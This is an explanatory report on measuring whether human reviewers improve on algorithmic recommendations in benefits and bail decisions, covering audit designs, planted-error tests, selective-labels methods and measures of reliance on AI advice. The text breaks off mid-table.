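Secret tests deceive people who may be doing their jobs honestly, and staff who find out may decide that their managers are trying to trap them. An office can avoid most of the deception by announcing that some cases will be tests without revealing which ones or when. It should also explain who will see the results and how they will be used. The announcement may make reviewers more careful, but, as at airports, this matters less if the testing never stops. A short, completely secret audit gives a better picture of ordinary behaviour once, but it reduces trust, which could make the next audit harder. For most offices, a general announcement seems the better choice.

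Staff are also likely to fear punishment. Individual scores should stay out of performance reviews unless each score is based on far more than five planted errors. The EDPS briefing warns more generally against making reviewers scapegoats when oversight fails, and recommends looking for causes such as excessive alerts or poor procedures. If most reviewers miss the same immigration error, the office should probably check its training and guidance first.

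Using real files raises a different objection. Claimants gave their information to get financial help, and may not expect an office to use it for testing staff. Removing names and addresses reduces the risk of identifying them, but an unusual illness or family history can still identify someone. Invented files are safer, if they can be made convincing enough. Their identity numbers should come from a reserved range so that a test can't become attached to a real person's record.

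The tests would add little work for reviewers. Fifty planted errors and 50 matched correct cases would add 1% to the office's 10,000 cases, or about 33 hours if each took 20 minutes. Building and checking the files would probably take longer. Running the tests only in quiet weeks would protect claimants from delays but wouldn't show how reviewers perform under pressure. It would be better to give reviewers slightly fewer real cases during the audit and employ extra staff to cover the difference. The tests may also benefit ordinary work, since the EDPS briefing recommends simulated anomalies partly to keep reviewers alert.

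The most serious objection is that planted errors could harm real claimants. Reviewers who expect them may start overriding correct recommendations, and if *f* rose by half a percentage point, the benefits office would make about 48 more wrong decisions. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* recommends such tests only where they don't harm reviewers' performance or affect individuals. The office should compare overrides of ordinary cases before and after it announces the tests, and have experts check a sample from each period. If unjustified overrides rise, it should pause the audit and correct the affected decisions.

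## How many algorithmic errors does human review prevent?

Planted errors show how well reviewers catch the kinds of error that an office thought to plant. To find out how many real errors review prevents, an evaluator has to compare the decisions made with review against those the algorithm alone would have produced in the same cases:

net errors prevented = errors corrected − errors introduced = *N* × [*p* × *h* − (1 − *p*) × *f*]

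Group A, whose reviewers read the files, corrected 300 errors and introduced 100, so it prevented a net 200. Group B, which overrode at random, corrected 20 and introduced 380, so it added a net 360. At the benefits office, where *p* is 5%, review reduces errors only if *h* is more than 19 times *f*. In Group A, *h* is about 57 times *f*.

A positive result doesn't prove that the office was right to adopt the algorithm. Group A's review reduced wrong decisions from 500 to 300, but if the same staff would have made only 250 mistakes without an algorithm, the office was better off before. Testing this requires separate evidence of how many mistakes staff make when they work without an algorithm.

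### Auditing accepted and overridden cases

An office can estimate *h* and *f* by asking experts to recheck some of its cases. Since overrides are rare and full of information, the experts should check a larger share of them than of the accepted recommendations. An audit of Group A might look like this:

| | Accepted | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 9,600 | 400 |
| Cases rechecked | 480 | 100 |
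| Algorithm found wrong | 10 | 75 |
| Cases that each rechecked case represents | 20 | 4 |
| Estimated algorithm errors | 200 | 300 |

Reviewers caught 300 of an estimated 500 errors, so *h* is about 60%. The other 25 overrides in the sample replaced a right answer with a wrong one, which implies that reviewers introduced about 100 errors.

The fourth row covers the weighting. The experts checked one in 20 accepted cases and one in four overrides, so each error they find in an accepted case counts as 20 and each error they find in an override counts as four. An auditor who pooled the results without these weights would wrongly conclude that reviewers had caught 75 of 85 errors, an *h* of 88%.

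The estimate of 200 missed errors rests on only ten cases. The Wilson formula gives a plausible range of about 110 to 365, which puts *h* between 45% and 73% even if the count of corrected errors is exactly right. Net errors prevented is easier to estimate, because accepting a recommendation neither corrects an error nor introduces one. The 100 overrides alone are enough to estimate that Group A prevented between about 125 and 260 errors. An office that only wants to know whether review does more good than harm can therefore skip the accepted cases, but it will not learn how many errors reviewers miss.

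Sampling error-prone cases at a higher rate makes the estimate of missed errors more precise. Suppose 1,600 of the accepted files are complex and contain 160 of the 200 missed errors. If experts check 240 complex files and 240 simple ones, counting each complex file as about 7 files and each simple one as about 33, the estimate from these 480 files is as precise as one from a random sample of about 820.

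*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to audit medical AI systems. A language model first rated every decision for potential harm, and clinicians then rechecked a sample that included extra cases from the groups the model had rated unsafe. Weighting by the probability of selection corrected for this oversampling. The clinicians' ratings were essential because the model rated 50% of decisions as potentially unsafe, while the clinicians rated only 23.5% that way. An automated check can help select files for expert review, but it is a poor substitute for that review.

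The experts should not know what the algorithm or the reviewer decided, so the office should mix accepted and overridden cases and have a clerk compare the experts' answers with those decisions afterwards. Experts who know that a colleague agreed with the algorithm may read the file less carefully. If this made them overlook half of the errors that reviewers missed, they would find five instead of ten, and the estimate of *h* would rise from 60% to 75%.

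Experts also make mistakes, and these matter most where real errors are rare. If they wrongly marked 1% of the correct recommendations among the accepted cases as errors, they would report about 15 errors instead of 10, and *h* would appear to be about 50%. A second expert should therefore check every apparent error. Chen and colleagues had three annotators rate each decision and sent the widest disagreements to a senior physician.

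Sometimes an organisation has data only on the harmful recommendations. Chen and colleagues cite a medical system in use where 67 of 115 harmful AI recommendations reached the final clinical record. Clinicians apparently stopped the other 48, an *h* of about 42%. Nobody can calculate the net benefit without a count of the good recommendations clinicians changed.

### When the decision hides the outcome

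Experts rechecking a benefits claim can usually tell from the file and the rules whether the decision was correct. In a bail case, the correct decision depends on what the defendant would do if released, which nobody learns if the judge detains them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

When a judge releases a defendant whom the algorithm recommended detaining, the defendant's later behavior shows whether the override was a mistake. Researchers can't check this when the judge detains a defendant whom the algorithm recommended releasing, because they never observe what the defendant would have done if free.

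Released defendants with the same age, charge and record may be a poor guide to how detained defendants would have behaved, because the judge may have detained them for something that isn't in the data, such as a threat made in court. According to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), ignoring such factors leads to misleading evaluations. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) also describes defendants who look so dangerous that every judge detains them, which leaves no similar released defendants to compare them with.

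Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution, called contraction, in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). It relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a court assigns 1,000 defendants at random to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 900, and the strict judge releases 700, of whom 60 miss court. The evaluator ranks the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by the algorithm's risk score and removes the riskiest 200. The outcomes of the remaining 700 are known. If 45 of them missed court, the algorithm did better than the strict judge while releasing the same number of people.

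Contraction needs random assignment and at least one very lenient judge. It can't show what would happen if the algorithm released more than 900 people. It also leaves out the 100 people the lenient judge detained, some of whom the algorithm might have released.

### Do judges improve on the algorithm?

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) used differences between judges to study overrides. They analysed 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

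A judge might override the algorithm because they are stricter or more lenient than its designers, or because they disagree about who is risky. To isolate the second reason, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended.

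Some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. They plotted each judge's release rate for the group against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They drew a straight line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. Because the court assigned judges more or less at random within each shift, the point where the line reaches 100% estimates the misconduct rate for the whole group. The researchers repeated this for a range of risk scores.

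About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points (standard error 0.5). An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random, but this figure is much less certain. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all of them.

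The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, so a court could not have identified them by their override rates. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but experience made no clear difference.

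These results depend on two assumptions. The first is that the straight line gives a good estimate for people whom most judges detained. The researchers tested this by extending the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assuming the best or worst about everyone else, and still found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Without random assignment, that share could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

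The second assumption is that judges were trying only to prevent misconduct, as the law in that city requires. A judge who released a single parent despite a high risk of a missed hearing would look unskilled in this analysis. The results changed little when the researchers counted only violent crime or weighted each type of misconduct by its social cost, but no outcome measure can capture every reason a judge might have for leniency.

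*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) tests whether any plausible goal could explain a judge's decisions, which requires weaker assumptions than specifying a single goal. Suppose a judge has one limit on acceptable risk for all defendants of the same race and age group. The judge should then release everyone whose risk is below the limit and detain everyone whose risk is above it. Now suppose that 35% of one group of released defendants miss court, while in a group of detained defendants of the same race and age, at most 20% would have missed court if released. No limit could produce that pattern, even if the judge had private information about each person, so the judge must have misjudged the risks.

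The upper figure for detained defendants comes from other judges who released similar people, so this method also relies on something close to random assignment. The researcher must also decide in advance which characteristics may affect a judge's goals. If every characteristic could, any pattern of decisions would be defensible and the test would find nothing.

The test found that at least 20% of the 25 busiest bail judges in New York City from 2008 to 2013 made systematic mistakes. This is compatible with the much higher share that Angelova and colleagues found elsewhere, because the test detects only mistakes that no permitted goal could justify. It also covers judges' predictions in general, not their overrides of a particular recommendation.

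An earlier draft, Rambachan (2022), reports that the mistakes came mainly from very low-risk and very high-risk cases, where judges responded too little to the difference in risk. Letting an algorithm decide only those cases never made results worse and improved them by up to 20%, on a measure that combines missed court dates with the number of people detained. Replacing the judges entirely could improve results or make them up to 25% worse, depending on how bad detention is compared with a missed hearing. This is a good reason to measure the value of review separately for different kinds of case. An office's reviewers might prevent many errors in complex claims but introduce more than they correct in simple ones.

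Better statistical methods have not removed this limit. When the judge sees information that is missing from the data, the method in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) still needs further assumptions to give a single figure rather than a range of possible results.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

An experiment can replace some of these assumptions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomised whether a judge saw the output of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that scores the risk that an arrested person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or release on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The judge made the final decision in every case.

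Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. These figures come from the counts in a 2024 version of the paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues:

| | Judge did not see recommendation | Judge saw recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Algorithm recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
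| Judge and algorithm disagreed | 30.1% | 24.5% |

In the last row, the judge's override rate was 24.5%, but the judge would have disagreed with the algorithm about 30% of the time without seeing its advice, so the recommendation pulled some decisions towards it. Without a control group, the override rate might have suggested that the judge was thinking independently.

To compare the quality of decisions, the researchers asked what each person would have done if released on a signature bond. A decision could be wrong in two ways, by releasing someone who was then arrested for a new crime or by requiring cash bail from someone who would not have been arrested. Only the first kind of error is visible in the records.

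Randomisation makes it possible to measure the difference in unnecessary cash bail without observing unnecessary cash bail itself. In two randomly assigned groups of 1,000 people, about the same number in each, *H*, would stay out of trouble if released. If the judge working alone releases 600 of these *H* people, the other *H* − 600 face unnecessary cash bail. If the judge with the recommendation releases 610, *H* − 610 face it, which is ten fewer whatever *H* is.

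Seeing the recommendation made no significant difference to either error. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) had found hints in preliminary data that the tool led to fewer unnecessarily harsh decisions for women and stricter decisions for men it rated as risky. The later analysis, which measured errors differently, found no significant improvement for either sex.

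That comparison shows what the algorithm added to the judge's decisions. Net errors prevented depends on what the judge added to the algorithm, so the researchers also needed to know how the algorithm would have done alone. No group in the trial received purely automated decisions, but the researchers could compute the recommendation for every case. When the judge and the algorithm agreed, the result would have been the same either way. When the algorithm recommended cash bail and the judge released the person, the researchers could see what happened next. The outcome is unknown only when the algorithm recommended release and the judge required cash bail, which happened in 70 of the 948 cases where the judge saw the recommendation. The researchers calculated the best and worst possible results for these cases, which gave them a range instead of a single estimate.

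Even across that range, the algorithm alone would have required unnecessary cash bail significantly more often than the judge did. When the outcome was new arrests, the judge working alone was clearly preferable to the algorithm alone if unnecessary cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by an arrest. At lower ratios the result was ambiguous, and the algorithm alone was not clearly preferable at any ratio tested. Comparing the algorithm alone with the judge who saw its recommendation gave similar results.

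The two studies measure different things, which may explain why this result looks like the opposite of what Angelova and colleagues found. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so they measured only how well judges chose whom to release. In Wisconsin the algorithm recommended cash bail far more often than the judge required it. The judge may have avoided unnecessary cash bail mainly by being more lenient, and the county might have achieved much of the same benefit by changing the formula that turns scores into recommendations. An agency that finds its reviewers prevent errors should check whether adjusting a threshold would prevent many of the same errors, because that costs much less than reviewing every case.

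The Wisconsin results also come from one county and about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial. The method assumes that people who were arrested didn't know whether the judge had seen the recommendation, and that seeing it in one case didn't affect the judge's decisions in others. The second assumption could easily fail if judges learn from the tool over time. The researchers reduced this risk by analysing only first arrests.

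A benefits office could run a similar trial of human review by randomly choosing some recommendations to take effect without it. The difference in wrong decisions between the two groups would directly estimate the net number of errors that review prevents. Many laws would forbid this for refusals, but an office might be able to do it for low-risk payments.

### Estimating the errors nobody found

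Where outcomes aren't available and rechecking thousands of accepted cases is too expensive, an office can estimate the number of missed errors from the ones it did find. In the early 1970s the software engineer Harlan Mills proposed a way to do this for computer programs. A tester plants known errors in a program and sees what share of them the checkers find. If the checkers find real errors at the same rate, then

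total real errors = real errors found × planted errors / planted errors found

Suppose Group A's reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors and also correct 300 real ones. The formula gives a total of 300 × 50/30, or 500 real errors, so the reviewers missed 200. With only 50 planted errors, chance alone could plausibly put the total anywhere from about 415 to 650. The office must also have experts confirm which overrides were justified, because counting all 400 overrides as real errors would raise the estimated total to 667.

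The formula is accurate only if the planted errors are about as hard to catch as real ones. If the planted errors are too obvious and reviewers catch 45 of the 50, the estimated total falls to 333. The office would then believe it had missed 33 errors when it had missed 200.

Capture–recapture avoids planting anything. Biologists use it to count animals: they catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many of a second catch have marks. In an office, two reviewers check the same cases independently, and

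total errors = (errors found by the first × errors found by the second) / errors found by both

Suppose two reviewers check the same 1,000 recommendations. The first finds 30 errors and the second finds 25, including 15 that the first also found. The first reviewer therefore found 60% of the second reviewer's errors, and so probably found about 60% of all errors. This gives an estimated total of 30 / 0.6, or 50. Together the reviewers found 40 different errors, so about ten remain.

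This works only if an error that one reviewer catches is no more likely than any other to be caught by the second. In practice, some errors are easy for everyone and others are hard for everyone. Suppose that 30 of the 50 errors are easy and each reviewer catches 90% of them, while 20 are hard and each catches only 10%:

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual errors | 30 | 20 | 50 |
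| Found by each reviewer | 27 | 2 | 29 |
| Found by both | 24.3 | 0.2 | 24.5 |
| Found by at least one | 29.7 | 3.8 | 33.5 |

The formula gives 29 × 29/24.5, or about 34 errors, which suggests that the reviewers missed hardly any, when they actually missed 16 or 17. The overlap is large because both reviewers found the same easy errors, not because they were thorough. An error that neither could ever find, such as one involving a disability that the file doesn't mention, would not affect the estimate.

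Letting the reviewers discuss the cases would make this worse, and so would showing them both the algorithm's recommendation, since it could lead them to overlook the same mistakes. However, the formula will give too high a total if one reviewer concentrates on income and the other on immigration rules, because they will find few of the same errors. When two reviewers have similar training and read files in the same way, it is safest to treat the result as a minimum.

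### Counting costs as well as errors

Net errors prevented treats every mistake as equally bad, and a different weighting can reverse the result. Suppose Group A's 400 overrides break down like this:

| | Errors corrected | Errors introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful payments | 280 | 20 |
| Wrongful refusals | 20 | 80 |

The group prevented 260 wrongful payments but caused 60 more wrongful refusals than it corrected. If a wrongful refusal is five times as bad as a wrongful payment, the review did more harm (60 × 5 = 300) than good (260). The two are equal when a wrongful refusal is about 4.3 times as bad. Publishing this break-even ratio, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did for cash bail, is better than choosing a single weight, because readers can then decide for themselves how bad each error is.

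Errors of the same type also differ in severity, since losing a home does more harm than losing £10 a month. During the audit, experts can score the likely harm of each error, as Chen and colleagues did on a scale from none to severe, and record it separately from whether the decision was wrong. But when ten people with clinical backgrounds rated the same 50 AI errors, their agreement on which ones could cause moderate or severe harm was only slightly better than chance. An office should therefore agree on examples of each level before scoring begins, and test whether different scores would change its conclusion.

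Reviewers' time also costs money. If each of the 10,000 cases takes 20 minutes, Group A spends about 3,300 hours to prevent 200 errors, or nearly 17 hours per error. That expense may be justified to prevent a wrongful eviction but not a £10 overpayment.

### Effects outside the case

Correcting one error can lead to another later. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving AI systems feedback after a first error in a medical case and tracking their next two decisions. Detailed corrections fixed the original error 74% of the time, compared with 25% when the feedback only told the system to reconsider. But a new, potentially unsafe problem followed 30% of the detailed corrections and 20% of the instructions to reconsider. The systems were probably still relying on the correction after new test results had made it out of date. Similarly, a reviewer in a benefits office might correct someone's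 income for one month but leave a figure in the file that makes the next month's payment wrong. An audit of only the first month's decision would count the correction as a success and miss the later error.

Review may also prevent errors that never appear in a case file. Developers who know that staff will report mistakes may test the algorithm more carefully, and people may be less likely to submit false claims if they expect a person to read them. Both effects would lower *p*, leaving reviewers fewer errors to correct. If developers fixed a fault because they expected review, and that fault would have caused 300 wrong decisions, review would have prevented 300 errors, but the case-by-case count would include none of them.

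The effect could also be harmful. Developers may test less if they expect reviewers to catch whatever they miss, and Green argues that officials may adopt a worse algorithm because human oversight makes it seem safe. If the benefits office chose an algorithm with 500 errors over one with 250 because it expected human review, the 200 errors Group A prevented would not make up for the 250 extra errors.

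To measure these effects, an evaluator has to compare whole offices or programmes, because all cases in an office share the same developers and the same reputation for checking. A government could introduce review in randomly chosen offices first and compare their total errors, including those in the algorithm's recommendations, with those of the offices still waiting. All the offices would need to be free to change their algorithms; otherwise, the trial could not detect any effect on developers. Such a trial would need many offices and perhaps several years.

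## Did the reviewer agree or defer?

When a reviewer sees a recommendation first and accepts it, the record does not show what they would have decided alone, and collecting more such records won't help. To tell agreement from deference, an evaluator must either get a judgment made without the recommendation, as in the Wisconsin bail trial, or change the recommendation and see whether the decision changes.

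### How far do people move towards advice?

Psychologists who study advice use the judge–advisor system, in which the person making the decision (the "judge") records an answer, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people rely on AI, 20 of which used a sequence of this kind.

When the answer is a number, the usual measure is

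weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a reviewer at the benefits office puts a claimant's weekly housing costs at £40, sees that the algorithm estimates £60, and settles on £55. The reviewer moved £15 of the £20 towards the algorithm's figure, so the weight of advice is 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it.

A high weight can be the right response to good advice. If the errors of the person and the algorithm are independent, and neither tends to be too high or too low, the weight that makes the final answer most accurate on average is

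best weight = σ*h*² / (σ*h*² + σ*a*²)

where σ*h* is the standard deviation of the human's errors and σ*a* is that of the advice. If these are £20 and £10, the best weight is 400/500, or 0.8, and the reviewer with a weight of 0.75 relied on the algorithm slightly too little. With the best weight, the final answer's errors have a standard deviation of about £8.90. Splitting the difference gives £11.20, which is worse than copying the algorithm.

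The reviewer's and the algorithm's errors may not be independent, because both often use the same file and a misleading payslip can lead both to the same error. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight in this example rises to 1, since the reviewer's own estimate no longer improves the result. An auditor therefore can't call a weight excessive without knowing how accurate each is and how often they make the same mistakes.

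The formula also fails when the first answer equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. If the two are close, a small change can produce a large weight. For example, a reviewer who starts at £59, sees £60 and ends at £62 gets a weight of 3. A reviewer who starts at £40, sees £60 and ends at £35 gets −0.25. Moving past the advice or away from it may be sensible if the advice prompted someone to reread the file. Evaluators who change such values to 0 or 1, or drop them, should report how many there were. Evaluators should also show the spread of the weights, because an average of 0.5 could mean that everyone splits the difference, or that half the reviewers copy the algorithm and half ignore it.

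### Do people correct the largest errors?

Changing a recommendation does not prove good judgment either. In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 184 people predicted how American school students had ranked in a maths test, using a short profile of each student. The answer box already contained a recommendation, which participants could submit or change. They changed 63% of the recommendations.

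Participants changed the worst recommendations less often than the others. They adjusted 60% of the recommendations that were at least 26 percentiles from the student's true rank, compared with 64% of those with smaller errors. When they made a change, they moved the worst recommendations by an average of 9.6 percentiles and the others by 11.3. Their final predictions were off by an average of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 for another 108 people who had to submit the recommendation unchanged.

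The task may explain part of this failure. A student's rank depends on many things that a profile leaves out, so a recommendation could be 30 percentiles wrong without any sign of it in the profile. The participants were mostly students at a Swiss university and received no feedback. The experiment is better evidence that frequent changes shouldn't be treated as a sign of good oversight than that reviewers would miss a large error visible in the file.

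The study also provides a rare test of whether people defer to advice because it comes from an algorithm. Some recommendations came from a statistical model and others from another person, but the researchers selected them to be within two percentiles of each other. Participants were about equally likely to adjust either kind, but when they did, they changed the human recommendations by about 0.9 percentiles more. Knowing that the advice came from an algorithm therefore made people follow it slightly more closely.

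### Reliance in yes-or-no decisions

A person making a yes-or-no decision can't move three quarters of the way to the advice. Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures for such decisions, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the formulas:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person's first answer was wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
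- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person's first answer was right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Ideally both would be 100%. The dengue experiment used these two measures to compare its balanced and unbalanced models.

Both measures leave out cases where the person's first answer already matched the advice. As von Felten and colleagues explain, someone who keeps a matching answer may be relying on the advice or on their own judgment, and we can't tell which from the data. Leaving these cases out is reasonable for measuring reliance, but in some of them the person and the algorithm made the same error, and an office still has to count those errors.

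Suppose reviewers at the benefits office record a first decision on 1,000 cases before seeing the algorithm's recommendations, 50 of which are wrong. Their first decisions match the recommendations in 800 cases, including 20 where both are wrong. In the other 200, the algorithm is right 170 times and the reviewers are right 30 times. The reviewers then see the recommendations and can change their decisions. The table shows two possible results, assuming that no reviewer changes a decision that matched the algorithm's.

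| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a right recommendation (of 170) | 160 | 145 |
| Switched to a wrong recommendation (of 30) | 0 | 15 |
| Relative AI reliance | 94% | 85% |
| Relative self-reliance | 100% | 50% |
| Final agreement with the algorithm | 96% | 96% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 30 | 60 |

The reviewers would have made 190 wrong decisions alone, and the algorithm 50. Both groups made far fewer wrong decisions when they saw the recommendations, but only Group C made fewer than the algorithm.

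### Too much reliance, or reliance in the wrong cases?

Groups C and D relied on the algorithm equally often, although Group D's poor relative self-reliance might suggest that it trusts the algorithm too much. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the algorithm's answer when it differs from their own. Each group did so in 160 of the 200 disputed cases, or 80%.

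The framework compares people's results with three standards, which are easy to calculate for these 200 cases:

- The baseline is the result of always following whichever source is better overall. Here that is the algorithm, which is right 170 times.
- The benchmark is the result of choosing the better source case by case, as well as the available information allows. If the files contained enough information to settle every dispute, this would be 200.
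- The constrained benchmark is the best possible result for someone who relies on the algorithm as often as the actual reviewers do. Following it 160 times, always when it is right, gives 190 right answers.

The drop from 200 to 190 is the reliance loss, caused by following the algorithm too often or too seldom. Any further drop is the discrimination loss, caused by following it in the wrong cases. ("Discrimination" here means telling cases apart.) Group C got 190 cases right, so it had no discrimination loss. Group D got 160 right, so it had a reliance loss of 10 cases and a discrimination loss of 30. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, which is 30 here, giving Group D a reliance loss of 0.33 and a discrimination loss of 1.

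A manager who told Group D to trust the algorithm less would therefore make things worse. The group already follows the algorithm slightly too seldom, and its main difficulty is recognising when the algorithm is wrong. (Signal detection theory would express this as a low *d′*.)

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers improved people's results when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, which led the original researchers to suspect over-reliance. The reanalysis confirmed that people relied on the AI too much, but this had very little effect on their results. Nearly all of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers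 to follow. Explanations would probably help more by showing which answers are doubtful than by raising or lowering trust in general.

An increase in "appropriate reliance" can hide the same problem. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%), and there was no sign that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

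The benchmark in Guo and colleagues' framework is difficult to work out. If every case is unique, a benchmark calculated from the known outcomes can include correct answers that nobody could have predicted, which makes the discrimination loss look too large. The researchers therefore also calculated a lower benchmark by grouping similar cases, and reached the same conclusions. The benefits office would have to check whether the files in the 30 cases the algorithm got wrong contained any sign of the error. If ten of them didn't, nobody could fairly expect reviewers to get all 200 cases right.

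### One group, three rates of over-reliance

Researchers don't agree on what to call these outcomes. Raees and Papangelis found three approaches in their 22 studies. Ten studies took a "traditional" view, which asks only whether the final decision follows right advice and avoids wrong advice. Another ten used the measures from Schemmer and colleagues, which the review calls the "appropriateness" view. The remaining two took a "dominance" view, concerned with whether the technology's influence helps or harms. Some cases get very different labels:

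| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

In the first row, correcting a mistake because of good advice counts as "appropriate reliance" under one scheme and as a kind of "over-reliance" under another.

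The choice of denominator matters even more. Group D accepted 35 of the 50 wrong recommendations, so on the traditional view its over-reliance is 70%. Schemmer and colleagues would count only the 30 cases where the reviewers' first decision was right and the recommendation was wrong. Reviewers switched to the recommendation in 15 of those, or 50%. A formula in the review's appendix divides the same 15 by all 200 initial disagreements, which gives 7.5%. An organisation could choose whichever figure suited it, so it should publish the number of cases for every combination of first decision, recommendation and final decision.

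The research also provides little evidence about professionals. Raees and Papangelis classed the participants in 20 of the 22 studies as novices, and seven studies used a simulated AI system.

### Testing for deference in live work

An office can apply the judge–advisor method to its own cases. Its software would show the reviewer the file, save a first decision and only then reveal the recommendation. The first decision should be locked so that nobody can later change it to match. This gives evidence about individual cases, which may also help to show a regulator that a person really judged them. However, reviewers who know the recommendation is coming may enter a hasty guess and start to think only after they see it. If they then switch, they would seem to have deferred even though they had thought about the case.

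Another option is to hide the recommendation in a random sample of cases. Suppose the office hides it in 1,000 cases and shows it in another 1,000. Reviewers' decisions match the algorithm 80% of the time when they can't see the recommendation and 96% when they can. Because the office chose the cases at random, the 16-point difference is an estimate of the recommendation's effect, with a margin of error of about three points.

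This also means that, leaving chance aside, in 16% to 20% of cases reviewers agreed with the algorithm only because they had seen its recommendation. The share can't be higher than 20%, because reviewers would have disagreed in only 20% of cases without the recommendation. It must be at least 16%, or agreement would not have risen as much as it did.

That influence may be good or bad. To find out, the office needs experts to establish which recommendations were right. If 50 in each sample were wrong, and reviewers behaved like Group C or Group D, the results would be:

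| Decisions that match the algorithm | Hidden | Shown (Group C) | Shown (Group D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations (950) | 780 (82%) | 940 (99%) | 925 (97%) |
| Wrong recommendations (50) | 20 (40%) | 20 (40%) | 35 (70%) |
| All recommendations (1,000) | 800 (80%) | 960 (96%) | 960 (96%) |

In Group C, all of the extra agreement is with correct recommendations. Group D would have rejected 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations without seeing them, but rejected only 15 after seeing them. Its agreement with wrong recommendations therefore rose from 40% to 70%, though with only 50 cases, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 49 percentage points.

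Hiding recommendations could harm claimants, because these reviewers decide 190 of 1,000 cases wrongly without help. The office should reveal the recommendation after the reviewer decides and, if the two disagree, let someone reconsider the case before the decision takes effect.

A hidden sample also can't detect all deference. Suppose a reviewer accepts a recommendation without opening the file, and would have made the same decision after reading it. The reviewer has deferred, but the decision is the same, so the case adds nothing to the 16 points. The comparison shows how often recommendations change decisions, and reviewers may defer much more often than that.

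Varying the recommendation in test files measures this kind of deference more directly. The office could give every reviewer the same invented claim, but show half of them a recommendation to pay it and the other half a recommendation to refuse it. If 95% of the first group and 35% of the second pay the claim, reversing the recommendation changed the payment rate by 60 percentage points. Reviewers who always accepted the recommendation would produce a difference of 100 points, and reviewers who judged only the file would produce one of about 0. The test works best with clear-cut claims, because in a close case it is reasonable to be swayed by an algorithm that is usually right. One of the two versions is always a planted error, so the office would need the same safeguards to keep reviewers from recognising the test and to prevent a real payment.

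### Does judging first change the decision?

Recording people's first judgments may change how they behave afterwards, because they have committed themselves to an answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and reported which of 33 findings were present. Eleven saw an AI system's assessment along with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own answers first and could revise them after seeing the assessment.

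The radiologists' final answers matched the AI's in 91% of cases when they saw its answers from the start and 89% when they judged first. The small difference suggests that most of the agreement would have occurred without deference to the AI. Much of it was easy to achieve, since the AI marked only 11% of the possible findings as present. When the AI did mark a finding as present, radiologists who saw this from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged first.

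Those who judged first revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and only about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's. They probably should have revised more, because the AI was right 94% of the time and their final answers were right 90%.

The researchers also looked separately at right and wrong AI assessments, using the findings on which they expected experts to agree most:

| Accuracy of radiologists' final answers | Saw the AI at once | Judged first |
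|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
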